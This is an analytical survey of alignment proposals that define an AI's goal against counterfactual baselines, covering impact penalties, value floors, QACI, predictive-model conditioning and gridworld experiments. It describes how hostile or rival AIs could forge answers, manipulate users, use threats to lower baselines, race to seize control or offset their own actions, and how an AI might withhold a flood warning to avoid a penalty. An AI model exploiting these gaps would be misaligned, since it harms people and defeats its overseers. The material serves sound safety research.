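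Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses a version of imaging that divides each world's probability among several alternatives, according to the chance that each would have come about, instead of moving it all to the nearest one. She needs it to define an existential catastrophe, which on one of her definitions is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In her main example, a dictatorship has taken over the world and used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows that it is permanent, and the population still hopes to overthrow it. If people then discover the truth, conditioning on the discovery makes the future look far worse, so the discovery would count as a catastrophe, when intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Imaging gives the intuitive answer because it moves the probability of worlds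 where the dictatorship could still fall to worlds where it could still fall but people have found misleading evidence that it cannot.

Greaves warns against the tempting thought "if people discovered this, the dictatorship would have to be permanent". Philosophers call such statements backtracking counterfactuals, because the reasoning runs from an event back to its causes. "If the AI were off, there would have to be a war" has the same form, and the 72% comes from reasoning this way.

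Imaging doesn't need a causal diagram, but it does need a measure of similarity between worlds. Armstrong considers a "closest world" version of his juror's task but leaves that measure for later. If the event is that the AI fails to start, the world most similar to one where it starts on Monday is probably one where it fails on Monday and starts on Tuesday. The simple version of imaging would then give a baseline that contains almost exactly the AI the designer meant to leave out.

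### One phrase, several worlds

In a short note, Kosoy asked readers to imagine that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, is "magically" not coming. She suggested that the most notable thing about our time might then be the beginnings of a mathematical approach to metaphysics. In an exchange about the note, she explained that she meant a causal counterfactual, which is different from learning that transformative AI is not coming. Learning that would imply that much of her thinking on related topics was wrong, and would lead to other conclusions.

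A reader was still unsure which world she had in mind. It could be ours, except that a god steps in whenever someone tries to launch such an AI. Or it could be a world with slightly different laws of physics, where such AI cannot exist but a civilisation much like ours reaches the twenty-first century. The reader guessed that she meant the second.

People would behave very differently in each of these worlds. If conditioning is the right reading, AI has probably turned out to be harder to build than experts thought, and people gradually lose interest. Under different physics, they may never notice that anything is missing. But if a god keeps stepping in, they see well-built machines repeatedly fail for no apparent reason, and their science and politics would soon focus on explaining why. A consulting AI that asked these three populations what they wanted would likely get three different sets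 of answers.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire

A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by naming a physical event, as Armstrong and Levinstein do in their work on low-impact AI. Their AI turns on when a signal passes along a wire, part of which runs through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They call the signal's passage X and the blockage ¬X. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds conditional on ¬X. They acknowledge that a causal notion might work better.

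Conditioning agrees with intervening if the chance that the gas blocks a signal is independent of everything else that matters. If the gas is exactly as likely to block a signal in war as in peace, learning that it was in a blocking state leaves the probability of war at 5%. But the result also depends on how the event is worded. Conditioning on "the AI is off" gives 72% again, because war can keep the AI off even when the gas doesn't block the signal. Conditioning on "someone sent the signal and the gas blocked it" gives 2.6%, because people are more likely to send the signal in peacetime. Armstrong and Levinstein treat "not turned on" and "blocked" as the same event, which is safe only if someone is certain to send the signal.

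Independence is also harder to secure than it looks. As they point out, the designer can make a blockage as unlikely as she pleases, because its rarity doesn't affect probabilities conditional on it. Those depend on the ratio between the chances of a blockage in different circumstances. Suppose that the gas blocks one signal in a million in peacetime, and that wartime vibrations raise this to ten in a million, a difference nobody would notice in testing. If the prior probability of war is 5%, its probability given a blockage is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

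Rare events also cast doubt on the theory under which they are rare. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of one in ten thousand to the hypothesis that its makers have misunderstood the gas and that it really blocks half of all signals. If the chance of a blockage is one in a million under the accepted theory, then after a blockage the probability of that hypothesis rises to about 98%. The conditioned baseline would consist almost entirely of worlds where the makers' physics is wrong. If the AI then judged the effects of a new technology in those worlds, it could miss a danger that exists in ours. An intervention avoids this problem because it sets the gas to "blocking" without treating the blockage as evidence.

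The penalty has to overlook the event itself. Any complete description of a world states whether the AI is running, so no such description is possible under both X and ¬X, and a direct comparison would find the two sets of worlds entirely different. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a vector V_w of perhaps billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

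R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The list leaves out anything too closely tied to the event, such as the AI's own electricity use. The AI also sits in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is on.

As soon as the AI sends a message, people know it is on. One remedy is to put a stand-in, such as a chatbot or a person, inside the box to reply if the AI is off. The non-action event is then an ordinary answer instead of silence, which gives the AI a reason to imitate the stand-in perfectly. To get useful work from the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. In their example, a random pick from a thousand stocks has a one in a thousand chance of being the best performer, and the AI's task is to produce a world like the one where the random pick was the best.

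People's reactions to a failed start cause more trouble. Armstrong describes two in *Humans get different counterfactuals*. People who are told that an event with a tiny probability has just happened may conclude that all their models are wrong and start behaving erratically. Or they may feel embarrassed and turn the AI on again.

His solution is to add an earlier obstacle that blocks the signal 1% of the time, and to prevent people from telling which obstacle blocked it. If the gas has a probability ε of blocking the signal, people who see a failed start will assign a probability of about 1 − 100ε to the earlier obstacle being responsible. The AI still defines its baseline by the gas, but the people in that baseline think a one in a hundred event has happened, so they stay calm. They will also have planned for a 1% risk, and may have committed in advance not to try again straight away.

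### Replacement AIs

Without such a commitment, the developers will usually try again after a failed start. The second attempt would start a replacement AI, which is a near-copy of the first. If they retry with probability 0.9 and the second start works, a replacement AI is running in 90% of the baselines, and only the remaining 10% have neither AI.

The effect on an impact penalty is severe. A near-copy in the same position would follow much the same plan as the original. If Q is the distribution of outcomes under that plan and B is the distribution with no AI at all, the baseline becomes

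0.9 Q + 0.1 B,

and the distance between Q and this baseline is exactly a tenth of the distance between Q and B. In the running example, a plan that leads to certain ruin is 0.60 away from the world with no AI. With replacements in the baseline, its distance falls to 0.06. The designer could make up for this by multiplying the penalty by ten, but as the chance of a retry approaches 1 the distance approaches zero, and no multiplier will help. An AI that destroyed the world would then count as having no impact, since its successor would have destroyed the world anyway.

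Floors are less affected by replacements. Let v be the value of the world with the AI running, and assume that a near-copy would achieve the same. If there is a 90% chance that a near-copy would replace the AI, the AI passes if v ≥ 0.9v + 0.1 × 0.46, which simplifies to v ≥ 0.46, the same floor as before. But this holds only if the floor is exact. Without replacements, Turner's 98% margin lowers the floor from 0.46 to 0.45. With a 90% chance of replacement, the condition becomes v ≥ 0.98 × (0.9v + 0.046), and the floor drops to 0.38. At 99% it drops to 0.15, because each copy can do slightly worse than the next one would and these small reductions add up.

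The counterfactual was meant to keep a consulting AI from influencing the people whose answers will define the goal. Replacements make such influence possible again, because in 90% of the baseline a near-copy has had the chance to influence those people. Only 6% of the baseline (0.1 × 60%) consists of free people who have never lived under the AI.

Making the developers wait before starting another AI does not help by itself. A critic of Armstrong and Levinstein's construction imagined that they would start a second AI three months after the first one failed. Both AIs could plan to build a device that goes off in the fourth month. The device would then go off on the same day whichever AI ran, so neither would have changed the outcome. The same critic considered developers who turn to some other safe design instead. If that design works, nobody needed the low-impact AI, and if it fails, the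 baseline contains a disaster for the low-impact AI to imitate. The second objection is hard to answer, but the first seems to overlook that the other design might work but take years longer or achieve less.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw the problem of restarts and suggested adapting the method of *Acausal trade barriers*. That post concerns two AIs that cannot communicate but can predict each other. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each can make ten of the items that the other wants or one of the items that it wants itself, and because they reason alike, both choose ten. To break up this arrangement, Armstrong replaces the first AI's utility function p with

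p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

which subtracts the paperclips expected if that AI had never come on. The staple-maker would have produced its ten paperclips regardless, so the first AI gets no credit for them and makes one for itself. Applied to restarts, the subtraction would deny an AI credit for good results that its replacement would have achieved. It is less clear how to use it against harm. As long as the penalty compares the world with a baseline that includes the replacement, a disaster that both would cause still looks like no change. Armstrong and Levinstein left the details for later work.

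### Reading the counterfactual reasonably

A commenter on Turner's non-obstruction post argued that restarts make the comparison between "on" and "off" a regress. If the AI had stayed off, people would have rebooted it or switched on a similar one. That AI's behavior would depend on a comparison with a third, and so on. The regress ends only when people give up, so in the deepest counterfactuals the only people still rebooting AIs are those who enjoy it. The commenter thought the AI might end up giving these people special weight, but admitted that the argument could be nonsense.

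The selection effect, at least, is real. Suppose that 10% of possible developers always retry after a failed start, and that the rest retry about 89% of the time, for an average of 90%. After forty failed starts, there is still an 11% chance that someone is trying, and more than nine in ten of those still trying are developers who always retry. For them, "on" and "off" lead to the same outcome, so the comparison rules nothing out.

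Turner replied that "off" means what the designers could reasonably achieve on their own. When he imagined this, he was not tempted to switch on a similar AI. His post had already limited the comparison to a reasonable period, such as a year, so that it would end before people deployed another transformative AI and the world changed rapidly. In the reply he suggested a month, to exclude other disasters that might soon end civilisation even without the AI.

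The reply succeeds as a defence of an informal concept, because readers can picture life without the AI well enough to follow the argument. But an AI that has to calculate the baseline forecasts a 90% chance of a retry, because the developers really would retry. A request to be reasonable does not specify which accurate predictions the AI should drop.

Neither time limit would exclude many replacements, because developers with a finished system can restart it the same afternoon. If half of those who would retry did so within a month, a near-copy would be running in 45% of the baselines by then. A one-hour limit might exclude most retries, but it would also exclude almost everything people could do by themselves.

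"Own power" is also difficult to define. The designer might remove every powerful AI from the baseline, but another of Turner's critics argued that a world without powerful AI has no clear boundary. Generations of improved and closely connected humans might also become extremely powerful at pursuing some goal, and it is unclear whether the baseline should exclude them too.

A narrower approach is to intervene on each restart attempt and block it. The developers would then be like the people whose launches a god prevents. After the tenth unexplained failure they would suspect sabotage, and that suspicion would affect their later decisions.

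The designer could instead intervene on the decision to retry, so that the developers fail once and choose to stop. The resulting world looks quite ordinary. But the designer has changed what people would do, and still has to define what counts as a retry. Restarting the same code clearly counts. Retraining on slightly different data probably should count, and a smaller model built by half the original team may or may not.

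Armstrong's arrangement with the two obstacles needs no such editing, because it changes how the developers would actually behave. If their commitment cut the chance of a retry from 90% to 5%, the distance for the plan of certain ruin would rise from 0.06 back to 0.57. The drawback is a 1% chance that the first obstacle blocks the signal and leaves the world without the AI. Armstrong excludes cases where that failure would be hideously dangerous. In the running example, an AI that stops the rival raises the value from 0.46 to 0.69, so the expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.23 = 0.0023.

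Keeping the promise is harder. Developers who had just seen a launch fail would know that a second attempt could add 0.23 to the value of the future, and they would be more tempted to try again if the world without their AI were more dangerous. A designer who relies on the commitment would therefore want someone other than the developers to enforce it, for example by holding a key the system needs to start. Even then, the commitment would bind only these developers, and the baseline would still include AIs built by others.

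## Rival AIs in the counterfactual world

Even if the developers keep their promise and do not replace the first AI, a rival AI built by another laboratory may take control. This happens in 30% of the baseline in the running example, and it affects copying, consulting and floors differently.

### Copying and floors when a rival would have won

A copier would have to undo any setback to the rival. Suppose investors abandon the rival's project when they hear of the copier's launch, and the rival's chance of taking control drops from 30% to 10%. The copier then has to restore the missing 20 points, either by reviving the project or by seizing control itself. If the designer's description of a world records only whether an AI is in control, both methods match the counterfactual world equally well.

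A description this coarse also undermines an impact penalty. An AI with its own goal could push the rival aside, take control in the same 30% of cases, and incur no penalty. The designer can add a variable for who is in control, but then replacing the rival and freeing people from it both shift 30 percentage points of probability, so they incur the same penalty.

The problem with a floor is that the standard drops quickly as the rival becomes more likely to take control. Let r be the rival's chance of taking control, and let the other rows keep their proportions. The baseline is then worth (1 − r) × 0.46 / 0.70, or about 0.66 × (1 − r).

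| Rival's chance | Floor | Largest chance of ruin that a gamble can carry and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 74% |
| 90% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 99% | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The gamble ends in either ruin or a good outcome. An AI that puts the rival's chance at 90% when it is 30% could accept a 93% chance of ruin, even though the world would have been worth 0.46 without the AI.

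### Consulting someone in the past

When an AI consults people in the counterfactual world, a rival AI there may write the answer instead. One defence is to consult people at a time before any rival could have reached them. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment group Orthogonal, proposed such a scheme, called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It computes the AI's goal from what a person would have written during a past interval if she had been given a different question.

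Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates several gigabytes of random noise in a file called the question. The user looks at the file, and an interval of perhaps a week begins. If the file had contained readable text, she would have spent the week on it and saved an answer with a cryptographic signature, a tag that is hard to forge. Since it contains only noise, she has nothing to answer, and she starts the AI after the interval.

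The file works as an address. The same gigabytes are unlikely to occur anywhere else, so they can pick out one computer at one moment within a mathematical description of the universe. The AI's goal refers to a counterfactual at that spot: replace the noise with a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions, run the world forward, and find the signed answer. In simplified form, the score of an action a is

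S(a) = Σ Q(f) f(a), summed over scoring functions f,

where f(a) lies between 0 and 1, and Q(f) is the weight of the answers that define f. The AI chooses one action that it expects to score well, and then halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI.

A week is a short time to decide what is good, so the user can write an answer that calls for another interval, in which she would find her notes in the file and have another week to work. She can also set up many intervals in parallel, so that an accident in one doesn't ruin the whole process. Leake regards the result as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

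The interval ends before the AI starts, so the AI cannot change what the user would have written and can only try to guess it accurately. The early date also excludes replacement AIs and leaves a rival far less time than a baseline that runs for decades.

### A hostile AI inside the interval

A hostile AI that appears after the interval can still interfere. The calculation searches the futures that follow the question for signed answers, and in some of those futures an AI might have taken control and produced vast numbers of forgeries. Leake proposes accepting only the matching answers closest in time to the question, which should mostly be the user's own. Leake and Persson build this rule into the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They also ask for a signature that people can compute but the AI guessing the answer cannot. The signature does little against a rival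 AI with the same equipment as the people.

Choosing the closest answer fails if someone launches a hostile AI on the Wednesday of the interval, which Leake lists as an open problem. The file ought to contain noise, so readable text in it would give the hostile AI strong evidence that its world is part of another AI's calculation. It would then have an unusually clear motive to control the answer, because the answer would let it influence the actual world. It could sign a scoring function that serves its own goal, or talk the user into signing one.

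If the rival's 30% risk is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to only about 0.07% a week. But a long deliberation runs through many one-week intervals. If the risks were independent, a chain of 1,000 intervals, or about 19 years of thought, would have a 50% chance of including a hostile AI in at least one of them. For 10,000 intervals, the chance would be 99.9%.

Treating the intervals as independent probably overstates the risk, because every interval is a rerun of the same week. If a rival had been due to launch that week, nearly every interval would include the launch. The actual week passed without a takeover, which is good evidence that nobody was about to cause one. Choosing a quiet week, and confirming afterwards that it was quiet, therefore removes much of the risk. However, small differences between reruns could still lead someone to launch a hostile AI. Even if the chance of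 this were one in a million per interval, a chain of 100,000 intervals would have roughly a 10% chance of including such a launch.

Running intervals side by side protects better against accidents than against an adversary. If the user dies in one interval, the others can see that an answer is missing. A hostile AI would leave notes that look ordinary, and later versions of the user would read them. The user could compare several answers and discard the one that differs, but original research rarely produces matching answers.

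The scoring rule also gives a rival influence in proportion to its weight. Suppose a hostile rival wrote 10% of the answers by weight. The honest answers give the best action a score of 1 and give 0.9 to a slightly worse action that grants the rival a concession. The rival's answers give the best action 0 and the concession 1. The best action then gets 0.90 overall and the concession gets 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.91, so the AI makes the concession. If the AI instead treated the scoring functions as parties to a negotiation, a rival could write one that rewards whatever people most dread, then win concessions in return for not pursuing it. Leake and Persson suggest a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to weaken such threats, but they are not sure it is the right choice.

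### Asking a predictor for research that an AI wrote

A similar problem arises with systems that only make predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a large language model as a predictor of the text that its data collection would find in the world. A user might give the model the heading of a paper that solves AI alignment and have it predict the rest. The user hopes to get research that people would do in some other world or in the future, but the most likely author of such a paper might be an AI.

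They compare this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game would most likely have come from exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. They also found a small example in a language model of the time, a version of GPT-3.5. It wrote an article on the future of AI and ended by attributing the article to an AI writer. (They note that fine-tuning may have biased this model towards describing itself as an AI.)

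The danger comes from conditioning. The predictor does not set the author to "human" by hand, but infers which history best explains the text. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1% to a hostile superintelligence already existing and being certain to publish a fake solution, because it knows that someone will ask for one. Suppose also that people would otherwise have a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem within the year. Given that a solution appears, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is

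0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

This is dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. A person of ordinary ability trying their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would also give bad advice. The training data doesn't have to include any hostile AI either, since the predictor only has to treat one as possible. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without a remedy, the method works only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

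### Remedies and their limits

The most modest remedy is to make less ambitious requests. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying requests for outcomes that are less and less likely, and stopping when the quality of the results no longer improves. Past that point, a more ambitious request makes it more likely that an AI wrote the result, without making the result better. At most, this method can produce work that some conceivable group of humans could do.

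To get more, the user can describe a world in which people have longer to work. The request might mention a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in AI investment, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. Suppose a disaster that delays AI has a 10% chance of happening, and researchers would then have a 20% chance of success. The chance that human work fulfills the request rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the probability of a hostile author falls from 91% to 34%. But it can't fall below the original 1%, because an AI that already exists could fake the disaster too. The method also depends on the probability the predictor assigns to the disaster. If that is 0.1% instead of the 10% the user assumed, the probability of a hostile author rises to 98%.

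Predicting only the near future gives new AIs less time to appear, but it also gives people less time to do the research. Training the predictor only on older data would lower the 1%, since a hostile AI is less likely to have existed then, but it would mean giving up recent data and many useful questions. If the predictor has seen the recent data and the user asks about a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, it may infer that the request is fiction or that someone has tampered with the record.

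Another approach is to divide the research into many short, separate predictions. Hubinger and colleagues advise against feeding the results of one into the next, because a year's work that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. QACI also passes notes forward, but it is less exposed to this problem because it replaces the file's contents directly instead of treating them as evidence about who wrote them. The user still has to judge whether the notes are her own. Even with separate predictions, if each has an independent probability p of a hostile author, one will turn up after about 1/p predictions on average.

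The remaining proposals do not try to make AI less common in the predicted world:

- The user can accept an AI author but describe a world where every major laboratory builds AI by a trusted method. This requires knowing such a method. If the predictor is certain that the method doesn't work, reports of its success will suggest mistakes or manipulation. It may serve best as a backup.
- The user can ask the predictor which requests are safe. People are more likely to work this out than to solve alignment as a whole, but the user still needs a reason to believe that the answer is human.
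- Developers can remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the predictor learns never to predict any. A single missed document would contradict that lesson, and a hostile AI could still manipulate a person into writing what it wanted.
- The user can accept only proofs that a machine can check, whoever wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that almost nothing people would want from a powerful AI could be formally verified, and that the checking system might itself have weaknesses.

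### Two AIs that justify each other

Suppose two laboratories build AIs, A and B, each with a floor. Their world is less troubled than the one in the running example, and is worth 0.9 if neither AI seizes control. Each laboratory thinks its own AI would rule badly and the other's would rule worse. From A's side, the values are as follows.

| | B abstains | B tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
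| A abstains | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A seizes control first | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If A is certain that B will seize control whenever A abstains, A's floor is 0.1. Seizing control first is worth 0.3, so this option is above the floor. The same reasoning applies to B. Whichever AI is faster takes over, and its developers can correctly say that the world would have been worse without it. Yet even by their own estimate, the result is worth 0.3 when it could have been 0.9.

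The designer can prevent this by removing both AIs at once:

E[V(W) | do(A and B both inactive)] = 0.9.

Since 0.3 is less than 0.9, this baseline forbids either AI to seize control.

The separate floors can fail even if neither AI is certain that the other will seize control. If A puts B's chance of seizing control at r, A's floor is 0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r = 0.9 − 0.8r. Seizing control meets that floor once r reaches 75%. If both AIs' estimates are below 75%, their floors forbid a seizure, which gives each AI reason to expect restraint from the other. If both estimates are above 75% and both AIs have goals that control would serve, each is right to expect the other to try to seize it. The same two AIs could therefore either hold back or race for control, depending on what they expected at the start.

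Joint removal works less well when B is under no such rule and really is about to seize control. Suppose that A could stop B and then return control to people, but that the damage along the way would leave a world worth 0.8. This is the best plan available, but it falls short of the 0.9 floor, and doing nothing is worth only 0.1. Since no plan passes, the designer has to specify what A should do in that case. Telling A to choose the best available plan would turn the floor into an instruction to maximise V, and A could then take over whenever it had no better option. A safer exception might allow A to stop B while still forbidding A to take control itself.

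### Which AIs to remove

Removing A and B achieves little if a third AI, C, would then take control, because the floor drops back to 0.1. A natural rule is to keep removing AIs until none of those left would seize control. But someone may later build another that would, so the rule must either cover AIs that do not yet exist or stop at some date.

Removing every AI from the baseline would be simpler, but it would remove useful ones too. If a system that screens for new pathogens keeps the baseline at 0.9, and the baseline would be 0.8 without it, then removing it would let A do 0.1 more damage. The designer could instead remove only the AIs that have the same kind of floor. That would stop A and B from justifying each other, but it would leave in any rival that has no floor.

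Hubinger and colleagues think that the world a predictor predicts probably has to contain no powerful AIs at all. They first consider a world where people have promised to ignore the predictor's output if a random number generator gives a certain result. This resembles the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which predicts a world where nobody reads its answer. This approach stops the predictor from influencing people directly, but other predictors might be forecasting what it would have answered, and people might read those forecasts.

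A chain of oracles can also extend a hostile AI's reach. If each oracle predicts text from one month ahead, that text could include the answer of another oracle, which predicts text from a month later, and so on. A message from an AI that nobody will build for years could then reach the present. People can break the chain by not using any oracle for a month after any answer is erased, because the world that each oracle predicts then contains no other oracle's answers.

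### A rival that worsens the baseline on purpose

So far, the rival's plans have not depended on this AI's goal. A rival that knows how the baseline works could do better by changing it. Suppose it builds a weapon that will go off if the AI doesn't act, raising the chance of ruin enough to lower the floor from 0.46 to 0.07. It then proposes a settlement that gives it most of the world's resources and leaves people with a future worth 0.15. The AI would have had to reject this settlement under the old floor, but the settlement is above the new one.

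The threat is easy to make because the rival has to carry it out only in the world where the AI doesn't act. The AI does act, so nobody finds out whether the rival was bluffing.

Copying gives the rival even more power, because the rival can in effect give the AI orders by announcing what it would do in the AI's absence. If the rival commits to covering a region with computer factories whenever the AI stays off, the copying AI has to make sure those factories appear. With consulting, a rival too weak to win in the actual world might still arrange to win in the baseline world and write the answers the AI consults.

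The designer could fix the forecast at a date before any rival knew about the rule. The floor would then stay at 0.46 if a rival later made a threat, but it would also stay there if real news changed the odds. If the rival's true chance of success had risen to 90%, perhaps no plan, including doing nothing, would still be worth 0.46.

A more selective remedy is to ignore only the dangers that a rival creates in order to influence the AI. The baseline would then contain what the rival would have done if it had expected its threats to be ignored. This clearly excludes a weapon set to fire when the AI is switched off. But the rival could get much the same effect by cutting its own safety testing and saying it was in a hurry. To tell a threat from ordinary carelessness, the AI would need to know the rival's reasons, which the rival can hide.

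### Whether to keep rivals in

The argument for including rival AIs in the baseline is that they actually exist. With the rival in the baseline, stopping it counts as an improvement, from 0.46 to 0.69 in the running example. People in the baseline who know about the rival can also ask the AI to stop it. If the designer removes the rival's row and rescales the others, the baseline is worth 0.46 / 0.70, or about 0.66. A plan that stops the rival but leaves a world worth 0.60 would then fall short of the baseline, even though it is much better than what would really happen without the AI.

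The objection to including rival AIs in the baseline is that any dangerous rival becomes an excuse for taking more risk. Including the rival raises the highest chance of ruin that the floor permits from 34% to 54%. Two laboratories can also cite each other's AIs to justify their own, as in the case of A and B.

The first argument works in reverse for a copier, which has a reason to stop the rival only if the baseline excludes it. If the baseline includes the rival, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly. If the rival is excluded, using the same three outcomes as before, doing nothing is 0.26 away from the baseline, while the plan that stops the rival and leaves people to choose is only 0.04 away.

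A consulting AI needs something in between. The rival should not be able to write the answers, but the people who write them should know it exists, or they may not think to ask for protection.

Floors are the hardest case, because the designer has to use a single number both to recognise a real improvement and to limit the harm done in achieving it. A designer could instead use two floors, an accurate one and one that leaves out the rival, and require any plan other than doing nothing to pass both. The plan worth 0.69 would pass both, but the gamble worth 0.50 would fail the second. The plan worth 0.60 would also fail the second, even though it leaves people far better off than they would have been without the AI.

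## Catastrophes the AI could have prevented

Pandemics, floods and accidental wars account for 10% of the baseline in the running example. Unlike a rival AI, they cannot exploit the rules an AI follows. A floor lets the AI prevent them, because fewer disasters make the world more valuable, and an AI that consults people would probably find that they want protection. Under an impact penalty, though, a town that would have flooded but stays dry counts as a large deviation. Whether the AI saves the town then depends on the size of the reward for the rescue and on which baseline the designer chose.

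### The penalty and its three baselines

The usual form of the penalty resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's:

R = R_task − λ d(s, b).

From the task reward it subtracts a weight λ times the distance d between s, the state of the world, and b, the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three choices of b:

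- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the AI began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing in place of its latest action. It has a new branch point at every step and takes everything the AI did earlier as given.

The simplest stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more, so the agent receives no penalty. The standard remedy is an inaction rollout, which forecasts two futures each time the agent acts. In one, the agent takes the action and then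 does nothing more. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The agent is penalized immediately for the difference between them.

### A dam above a town

Suppose a storm has filled a reservoir, and the water will flood the town below unless the AI closes a gate. The AI gets a reward of 10 as soon as it has saved the town. The distance between a saved town and a flooded one is 8, and λ = 1. The AI receives the penalty once, at the end, with the first two baselines, while the stepwise baseline penalizes it for the future effects of each act.

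| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the town | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Save the town, then let the flood through | 2 | 10 | −6 |

Under the inaction baseline, the highest-scoring plan is to close the gate, collect the reward and open the gate again. This is called offsetting, because the AI undoes the effects of its own actions to return to the baseline. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. With λ = 2, a lasting rescue scores 10 − 16 = −6, which is worse than doing nothing, while a rescue that the AI reverses still scores 10.

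The stepwise baseline removes the reason to reverse the rescue. Closing the gate incurs a penalty of 8, and reopening it incurs another 8, because by then the town would stay dry if the AI did nothing. The lasting rescue is now the best plan if λ is below 10/8, or 1.25, but above that the AI lets the town flood.

The starting-state baseline seems to do best. The town was dry when the AI began, so a flood counts as a change, and the AI would prevent it even without a reward. But for the same reason, the AI would keep the gate shut when farmers wanted to flood their rice fields in spring. This is interference, in which the AI prevents changes that people or natural processes would have caused.

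If nobody has offered a reward for the rescue, saving the town scores −8 under both of the other baselines. An AI whose only task is to run the dam's turbines would therefore let the flood happen. It would also have a reason not to warn anyone, because the penalty depends on how the world turns out. A warning that leads people to close the gate brings the same penalty as if the AI had closed it.

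The stepwise score also depends on how the AI prevents the flood. Suppose the town stays dry only while the AI runs a set of pumps. An inaction rollout forecasts what happens if the AI stops pumping after the current hour, so each hour of pumping appears only to delay the flood by an hour and receives a very small penalty. Closing a gate that stays closed receives the full penalty of 8 at once. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticise the assumption of inaction because an agent deciding whether to jump can't take into account that it would also prepare to land. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead.

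### How heavily impact should count

Naiff and Goel describe setting λ by starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. This may not be safe, because, as they and Lindner and colleagues point out, there may be only a narrow range of values, or none, at which the AI is useful but not dangerous. A designer who lowers λ in steps could go straight from a useless AI to a dangerous one.

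In the running example, there may be no suitable value of λ. Suppose the AI can prevent every disaster in the 10% row, and those ten percentage points are split between lasting bad choices and good outcomes in the same one-to-two ratio as before. The expected value rises by about 0.077, and the world moves 0.10 away from the baseline. Even if the task reward counts the whole gain, the AI will act only if λ is below 0.77. Suppose also that a plan the designer hasn't foreseen would earn a task reward of 0.5 and end in certain ruin. That plan lies 0.60 from the baseline, so the penalty rules it out only if λ is above about 0.83, which is too high for the AI to prevent the disasters.

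This happens because the distance measures how much the world changes, not whether the change is good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. They conclude that a good distance measure needs some notion of value, so an impact penalty runs into the same difficulty as a floor.

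### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. In the first, called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Taking the dish counts as interference. In the second, called Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt. It then has time to put the vase back, and doing so counts as offsetting.

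They combined each baseline with several distance measures. Their own measure, relative reachability, is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(0, r(b, x) − r(s, x)), summed over all N states x,

where r(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. It ranges from 0 if x is out of reach to 1 if the agent is already there. The discounted version gives lower values to states that take more steps to reach. The undiscounted version asks only whether the agent can get there at all.

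Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it interfered or offset. The results below are for discounted relative reachability.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | High | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | High | High |

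The starting-state baseline made the agent take the sushi away from the person, and the inaction baseline made it put the vase back on the belt to break. In both cases, the agent did worse than it would have without any penalty. These failures are fairly convincing because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the best behaviour. The successes are weaker evidence because the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the researchers chose the weights using a score that the agents could not see and that a designer would not normally have.

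A simpler distance measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, did not cause interference in Sushi. The moving belt put the starting state out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

The undiscounted version of relative reachability also avoided offsetting in Vase. It penalizes only lost options, and an agent that has lifted the vase can still put it back, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no reason to undo the rescue. Likewise, saving the town would incur no penalty at any λ as long as the AI could still open the dam's gate.

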